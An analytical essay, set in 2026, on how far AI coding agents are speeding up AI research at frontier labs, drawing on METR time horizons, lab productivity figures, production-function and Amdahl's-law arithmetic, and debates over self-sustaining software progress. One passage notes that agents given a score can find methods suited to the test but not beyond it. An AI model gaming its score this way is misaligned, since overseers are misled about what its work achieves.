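METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour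 task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Anthropic gives these horizons for its own models:

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | About 4 minutes |
| Early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 1.5 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
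| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The time horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, but the second increase is probably more impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the first year's growth was within the 2-to-30-minute range.

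The individual horizons are also rather uncertain. If two professionals finish a task in four hours and three others fail, METR counts it as a four-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's 12 hours might be 5 or 28. The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because the time the horizon takes to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

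METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, since they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be graded by a computer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of grading it automatically. A time horizon therefore measures how well an agent does the sort of job a company could send to a freelancer who knows nothing else about the project.

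### Building and running experiments

Anthropic's training-speed test, in which Claude reached a 52-fold speedup, works like a small experiment. Claude changes the code, times a run and tries again. It keeps the changes that make the code run faster, so it doesn't need a deep sense of which ideas are promising.

Agents have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the highest achievable score fifteen months later. Researchers often have to reproduce a paper before they can build on it, though doing so isn't original research.

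Agents can handle less clearly defined problems too. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally need two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave Claude, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions and counted a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

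"Open-ended" here means that the engineer doesn't know what the solution will look like, but does know what the problem is and can tell when it is solved. Fixing a crash is therefore quite different from deciding what Anthropic should study next.

OpenAI has some evidence that doesn't rely on an AI judge. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take those questions to another channel staffed by people. The researchers seem to be getting good enough answers from agents.

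Still, agents do better at some tasks involving code than at others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents working without human help succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

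The 25% is surprising next to Claude's 52-fold speedup, since both involve making code for AI models work well. One likely reason is that Anthropic's test uses a single program with a fixed set of checks, while code that serves models has to fit into a large system that other people keep changing. The model-serving tasks may also have been longer. A high score on a coding benchmark doesn't guarantee that an agent can write all the code a lab needs.

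### Reading OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI also estimated how often agents completed tasks of different lengths without human intervention. A task's length is the estimated time a person would need to complete it.

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large improvements for seven months, but researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. For example, if agents always succeeded at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, increasing the share of delegated tasks that are easy from 20% in March to 60% in October would raise the overall success rate from 22% to 46%. OpenAI measured almost exactly this rise for tasks of two to four hours. It warns that changes in delegation may affect the trend.

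The bias could also go the other way. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. If those tasks were also harder for their length, agents improved by more than the table suggests. OpenAI could check this by giving every new model the same set of old research tasks, much as Anthropic does with its training code.

How OpenAI judges success also matters, because its September report left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 60%. Research produces many uncertain outcomes, so the method excludes some of the tasks where agents' ability is hardest to judge. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so they aren't directly comparable with the September ones.

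On the other hand, a task that an agent can't finish alone may need only one correction from a researcher. An agent that saves a researcher five hours and needs only ten minutes of help is very useful, but the table doesn't count that as a success.

Anthropic measures how much of all its AI research and development work Claude leads. That share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so readers can't tell from the two numbers which lab has the better agents.

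### Why agents do worse inside the labs than on benchmarks

Agents have much shorter time horizons on real research tasks than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected on METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the expected horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply that agents achieved 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

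The table of OpenAI's success rates supports a figure of roughly this size. In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower for tasks twice as long. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, agents would succeed on 50% of tasks that take a little over two hours and 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes.

This calculation also suggests why the gap is so large. Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest difference in success rates produces an enormous difference in the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail regardless of length, because the researcher asked for something impossible or explained it badly. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent would then need to succeed at 94% of the rest, which it might manage only on very short tasks. METR designs its tasks to avoid most such failures. Naam discusses impossible tasks in a reply to critics.

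METR also times people who are new to a project. Someone who already knows the code might need one hour for a job that takes a newcomer three, so the same job would count as shorter inside a lab. This probably explains some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Progress looks faster on longer tasks. Agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than at tasks half as long in March. At 11 points per doubling, the 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks equals about two doublings in seven months, which is close to METR's rate of one every four months. Agents may be getting better at long tasks while still failing at a minority of short ones. Changes in delegation could also explain part of this pattern.

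Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much work a lab can hand over without supervision. But an agent that succeeds less than 80% of the time can still speed up research if researchers can easily spot its failures.

### Designing experiments

Agents can design experiments as well as run them, at least when people supply the problem and a way to score the results. In Anthropic's project on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, Claude agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

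The score measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model each method closed. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% when it learns from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% using only the weak supervisor has closed half the gap. In this example, the two human researchers' score of 23% would mean 64.6% of answers right, and the agents' 97% would mean 79.4%.

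The agents spent 800 hours on the problem, ten times the roughly 80 hours that two people would spend working ordinary hours for a week. But Anthropic says the agents' work cost about $18,000 in compute, or $22.50 an hour, so a lab could easily afford to run many such projects at once.

The result is still hard to interpret because the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Agents given a score to aim for can find a method that suits the particular test but is much less useful elsewhere. Human researchers make this mistake too, but a good one may notice that a result looks too dependent on the set-up and check it before using more compute. To do the same, an agent has to consider that the score it was given may be misleading.

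### Choosing what to study

Anthropic's next-step test is the best quantitative evidence about research judgement. Its judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time when the researcher had gone wrong, but the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

Claude's overall performance depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they go wrong at 20 of every 100 moments, Claude would have a better suggestion at about 13 of those 20 and at 16 of the other 80. A lab that always followed Claude would improve 29 decisions and gain nothing, or do worse, at the other 71. Claude's suggestions would be better most of the time only if researchers went wrong at more than two thirds of the moments. Claude could still be a valuable adviser, but someone would have to recognise when its advice was better.

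The judge, another copy of Claude, had to guess whether the model's suggestion would have worked, because there was no record of what would have happened if the researcher had followed it. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all of them were tested on the same moments. Anthropic's best model of November 2025, Opus 4.5, beat the researchers 51% of the time, so the rise to 64% took about five months. This limited kind of judgement seems to be improving.

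These choices also came midway through an investigation, after a researcher had decided the question was worth asking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's November update of its tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update included more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful.

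This failure is striking because designing an evaluation requires a lot of coding, which the models can do. The harder part is finding something important that existing tests don't measure. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

The way labs train agents may explain much of this weakness, because reinforcement learning needs a score and a lab may have to wait months to find out whether a research direction was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, on three of the four measures it examined: its general capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. All three depend heavily on questions with checkable answers. But an automatic benchmark can hardly detect progress in work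 that nobody knows how to score, so this doesn't prove that judgement has stood still.

Researchers who work with the agents every day also criticised their judgement in interviews for OpenAI's November report, and complained about "AI slop". When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people. But they said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of AI at coming up with ideas.

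The change between the two models is the best sign so far that agents are starting to contribute ideas to frontier models. It is inconclusive, because "helped to generate" could mean that Codex proposed the central idea or only that it produced the chart that gave a researcher the idea.

### Judging results

Once an experiment has finished, someone has to decide whether to trust the result. Agents can help when there is a clear standard for what counts as a mistake. Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that led to incidents on claude.ai.

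Agents do worse when the standard is less clear. Another task in METR's update asked models to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. AI researchers also have to weigh arguments that no quick experiment can settle, such as those about whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

OpenAI's mathematical work shows how much checking a large number of AI results can require. On 6 October 2026, the company released a large set of results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians can catch such mistakes by writing a proof in a language that a computer checks. AI researchers have no such checker for the claim that a change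 will improve a much larger model, so they have to train the larger model or trust someone's judgement.

### How much progress depends on judgement

Favaro and Clark of Anthropic doubt that weak judgement would hold labs back much, because they think most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks. They estimate that setting directions makes up less than 10% of the work.

Choosing which experiments to run can have a large effect on the results, even if it is a small share of the work. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 sizeable experiments a month, and its agents suggest 1,000 plausible ideas, of which 50 would work. If the lab picks at random, it finds about 5 of them. If its researchers' picks are three times as likely to work, it finds about 15. Agents that write the code instantly don't change either number. Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas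 and projects than they can pursue, so faster agents may make good judgement more valuable.

Favaro and Clark's argument is strongest when experiments need little compute. A lab doesn't need to choose well between 1,000 ideas if it can try all of them on a tiny model and keep the best. That works only if success on a tiny model predicts success on a large one, which it didn't reliably do in the project on weak supervisors. In much of AI research, small tests can probably rule out most bad ideas but not identify the best of the rest.

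Favaro and Clark also suggest that research taste may be a skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Records of old research sessions show which choices worked, so labs might be able to train this skill by rewarding a model for making similar choices in new sessions. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test gives this idea some support, but the test doesn't cover choosing what to investigate.

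For now, agents' weak judgement limits what a lab gains from having the best coding agent. A rival with a slightly worse agent can keep up if its researchers pick better experiments. If agents learn to pick experiments better than people do, the rival's researchers can no longer make up the difference, and the quality of a lab's agents will matter much more.

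## Does faster research work produce faster AI progress?

Faster research work has probably sped up AI progress, but by a much smaller factor than the labs' activity figures suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. A rival that wants to know how quickly it is falling behind needs an estimate of model improvement like METR's, which is much harder to obtain than activity figures.

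### How much more the labs are doing

Anthropic and OpenAI have published four main figures on how much their staff do with agents.

| Lab | Figure | When | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 times as much code merged per engineer per day as in 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Whether the extra code was useful |
| Anthropic | 4 times as much output with AI as without it, by the median staff estimate | March 2026 | Whether staff can judge this accurately |
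| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Mid-August 2026 | How much of the agents' work succeeded |
| OpenAI | $2,400 of AI use a day by the median researcher | Reported in November 2026 | What the company gained from it |

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code regardless of quality. AI-written code may also be wordier: in a 2025 trial by METR, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code output at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled in the next six months.

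The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse answer options and framing. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for the difference is that people use agents for jobs they would not have bothered to do by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

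OpenAI's figure for agent-workdays measures running time. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours logs 24 hours, or three standard workdays, even if three of the agents achieve nothing. The $2,400 is what a customer would pay for the same use, so OpenAI's own cost is probably lower. In mid-August the median was just over $600, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. The median researcher is unlikely to have become four times as productive by November.

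OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This measure tracks research progress more closely than lines of code do, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so researchers could have run more experiments even with the same agents.

### What trials and release data show

METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

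The tools have improved a lot since then. In METR's February 2026 follow-up, programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. They were also probably too low, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI likely helps most with those tasks. The trials can't establish how much agents help at a frontier lab in late 2026, but they show that a poll like Anthropic's could be badly wrong.

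Outside the labs, much of the extra coding activity doesn't reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

An AI lab's equivalent of a software release is a better model. A lab may turn extra code into results more efficiently than an ordinary software company, because training experiments show fairly quickly whether a change helped. But even perfect code can't speed up the work that isn't coding.

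### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work runs a times as fast, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/a)

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes ten days. Eight of them go on coding and running experiments, and two on choosing the experiment and interpreting the result. If agents do the eight days' work 10 times faster, it takes 0.8 days. The project then takes 2.8 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster.

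Making coding agents faster soon stops helping much. If they did the same work 100 times faster, the ten-day project would take 2.08 days, a speedup of 4.8. Even instant coding would give a speedup of only 5, because choosing and interpreting experiments would still take two days. If a rival's agents were only 10 times faster at coding but also halved the time needed for choosing and interpreting, its project would take 1.8 days, less than the project with the faster coding agents.

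Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs the same work as before. Anthropic's figures suggest that this has changed. Suppose, as Kwa does, that its researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding became instant, they would have twice as much time for everything else, so they could finish at most twice as many projects. With the same amount of code per project, they would write at most twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so they must be using at least four times as much code per project. Some of the extra code may be for additional checks and for testing more variants of an idea, which would make each project more valuable, and some may be for things nobody needed, such as unnecessary diagrams.

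### When researchers have to wait for chips

Agents can write a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but the lab still needs chips to run them. Economists describe how inputs such as labour and compute combine with a production function. A common one, with equal weights, is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, L is labour from people and agents, C is compute for research, and all three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is low, extra researchers mostly wait for chips. If σ is high, they can make up for scarce chips by designing cleverer or smaller experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = L^½ × C^½.

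The table shows how much research output rises if a lab gets more labour but no more compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Kwa uses formulas of this kind to estimate research speed from the eightfold rise in code. If coding was half of a researcher's work and σ between coding and other work is 1, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate stays close to 2.8 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. If σ is low, code output can rise eightfold only if agents have made coding more than 20 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If σ is high, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, so a speedup of less than 5 times is enough to produce eight times the code.

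To get from researchers' productivity to the speed of research, Kwa borrows weights from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who gives labour 0.55 and compute 0.45. Raising 2.8 to the power of 0.55 gives about 1.8, so an eightfold rise in code would make research about 1.8 times as fast. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as wordy as human-written code, the same steps give about 1.5. These estimates may be too low because they leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding, or too high because they count useless code as useful. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's calculation.

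At this level of automation, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) has surprisingly little effect on the speedup. With equal weights, 2.8 times the labour gives a speedup of about 1.5 if σ is 0.5 and about 1.8 if σ is 2. With 100 times the labour, the speedups are about 2 and 30. People who disagree strongly about where automated research will lead can therefore agree about how fast it is going now.

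The same formula shows how compute can make up for worse agents. Suppose the leader's agents multiply its research labour by 10 and a rival's multiply it by 7. With Greenblatt's weights and equal compute, the leader's research goes about 22% faster than the rival's. The rival can cancel this advantage with about 55% more research compute, which would be very expensive for a start-up but perhaps not for Google.

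### Whether software progress can feed itself

According to Cunningham and colleagues, whether progress accelerates on fixed hardware depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers often express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles.

Suppose a lab with fully automated research has done 100 units of research so far, and its agents do 10 units a month. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents. To keep the arithmetic simple, the extra agents start work only once each doubling is complete, and experiments need no extra compute.

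| r | Months for the first doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 23.2 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

When r is 1, the lab has to double its total research to 200 units, which takes 10 months. The next doubling needs another 200 units, but there are now twice as many agents, so it takes 10 months again. When r is above 1, the number of agents grows faster than the work each doubling needs, and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though the lab can still speed up by buying more chips.

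The size of r matters as well as whether it exceeds 1. If r is 1.2, the tenth doubling still takes nearly three months, so a rival a few months behind would have time to respond, at least early on.

### The dispute over r

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that r could well be above 1 for AI software in general. Davidson's later modelling with Tom Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to include both a rapid decline in the pace of progress and an explosion.

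Erdil and Besiroglu also object that labs made their past progress with rapidly growing compute as well as more researchers. Suppose that over some period a lab's researchers doubled once, while its compute for experiments and its software efficiency each doubled twice. If all the progress is credited to the researchers, r appears to be 2. But if labour and compute matter equally and σ is 1, the lab's total research input doubled 1.5 times, so each doubling of input gave only 1.33 doublings of efficiency. On fixed hardware, doubling the labour adds half a doubling of input, which gives 0.67 doublings of efficiency, so r is below the threshold rather than well above it.

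Davidson and Eth reply that automated researchers could get more from the same chips by running smaller experiments and choosing them better. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. How far this helps depends on σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted all research compute alike, σ was about 2.6, so labour could easily replace compute. When they measured compute by the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was close to zero.

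This difference depends on whether small experiments are good enough. A lab can run many more small experiments as its compute grows, but its largest models grow too, so the number of experiments it can run at full scale barely rises. If important discoveries need full-scale experiments, ten times as many agents would add almost nothing. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to choose between the two versions.

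Another objection to high estimates of r is that some algorithms work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the 2012 to 2023 efficiency gains they could explain came from the switch from older networks to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in very large ones. If labs discover the design while their runs are small and measure its benefit after their runs have grown, much of the apparent gain comes from growth in compute, which a lab with a fixed number of chips would not have.

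Davidson accepts the objection but thinks it makes little difference. Suppose a lab trains its 2025 model with 10^25 calculations and its 2026 model with three times as many. The lab would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the 2026 model using the 2025 algorithms, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. A fairer test is to train a model using the new algorithms and only 10^25 calculations, then estimate how many calculations the old algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25, the new algorithms are really 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that labs measure their progress every few months, so their compute grows little between measurements and the error is small.

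A small error could still matter if r is close to 1. Suppose the lab's research input tripled in the year its measured efficiency rose by a factor of 3.3. Dividing the doublings of efficiency by the doublings of input gives an r of 1.1. With the corrected gain of 2.5, r is 0.83. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the figures needed for this correction. Until they do, nobody outside the labs can say with much confidence whether r is above or below 1.

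### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Current progress is easier to measure than r. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on current progress. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

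The result depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's older models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do. Most of the underlying tests have clear answers, so they barely measure research judgement.

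Readers also have to take much on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR took no payment for the work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, so the finding is unlikely to reflect its own expectations. An estimate of about 2 is plausible, but the public evidence alone would support a lower one.

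Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as at least twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research, with AI as the plausible cause. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already reached it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

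### Whether progress sped up in the summer of 2026

Amodei dated the AI-driven acceleration to roughly the summer. Progress has accelerated, but probably in stages that began well before then.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Agents did very little AI research at that time. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and to labs' greater use of reinforcement learning. A faster trend doesn't prove that AI is improving itself, since human discoveries can have the same effect.

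From September 2024 to September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous best, GPT-6 Astra, by 5 points. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken more than four months, but Fable 5.2 came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with a doubling of the pace. However, the margin of error on a single model's score can be several points, so one release isn't enough to confirm that the trend has changed.

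The case is stronger when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that reading does not fit the internal models. However, METR's estimate starts from October 2025, so it measures an acceleration that was under way long before the summer. METR thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025, so a version of Amodei's claim in which AI became the main cause only in 2026 could still be true.

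OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published another kind of evidence, their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Labs often convert it to perplexity, where a lower number is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. It then began to fall with GPT-5.3, dropped a long way by GPT-6.2 Astra, and fell further in an unreleased model. GPT-5.3 appeared in early 2026, so the improvement started some months before the summer.

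Anthropic's loss curve goes back to Claude 1. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that it includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, so Anthropic was still making large gains at the end of the year.

Loss is an incomplete measure of progress because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's models became far better at coding in the years when their loss was flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. Still, the loss curves and the capability indexes all point to faster progress in 2026.

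### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra calculates how productive researchers would have to be for this to hold. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments grows as usual, labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of the algorithmic speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that researchers now need to be about 10 times as productive as they would be without AI.

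Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from their internal models, which fits. But staff reports are the weakest evidence available, and Kwa's estimate for the second quarter was only 2.8 times. Agents did improve between June and October, and Kwa deliberately excluded help with work other than coding. Even so, it would be surprising if researchers' productivity had more than tripled again in so short a time, so something besides labour may have sped up research.

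Compute for experiments is the obvious candidate to explain the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but labs use only part of their compute to train finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. If labour and research compute both triple, then under Greenblatt's weights the extra labour multiplies research speed by 1.8 and the extra compute multiplies it by another 1.6, which together triple it. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

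This is compatible with Kaplan's claims that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more. If Kaplan is right, Anthropic's gains came mainly from research rather than from larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments.

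Amodei is therefore probably right that AI research is speeding up AI progress, but the claim that AI is the main driver is less certain. Better agents may have caused part of the growth in research compute by making each chip more valuable to researchers. Whether progress comes mainly from agents or from compute still matters a great deal to a rival, which can buy chips even if it can't match Anthropic's agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it divides its compute and how much of its research AI performs. If other labs did the same for several years, outsiders could begin to separate the effect of better agents from that of more compute.

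## Can the leader keep the gain from its own coding agents?

A lab can probably keep the gain from its coding agents for months, but not years. Rivals can rent the agents, copy them, hire the people who built them or work out the same methods themselves. In late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best commercial ones by about three to seven months, depending on the measure, and the gaps between the top American labs were smaller. So even if agents speed up research a great deal, rivals may get much of the speedup too.

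### Renting the leader's agents

The simplest way to benefit from a rival's coding agent is to pay for it. The Chinese lab MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its own software, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI.

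A renter can start using a model the day the leader releases it, but the leader's own staff will already have a newer one. Suppose the leader's agents make its research 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimated for Anthropic, and the public version is three months old. In those three months, the leader would make about five months of ordinary progress. With a feedback strength of 0.06, the older agents' speedup would be about 0.3 lower, so the renter's research would go about 1.4 times as fast. The renter would get more than half of the benefit without building its own agents, provided it had enough chips to run its experiments.

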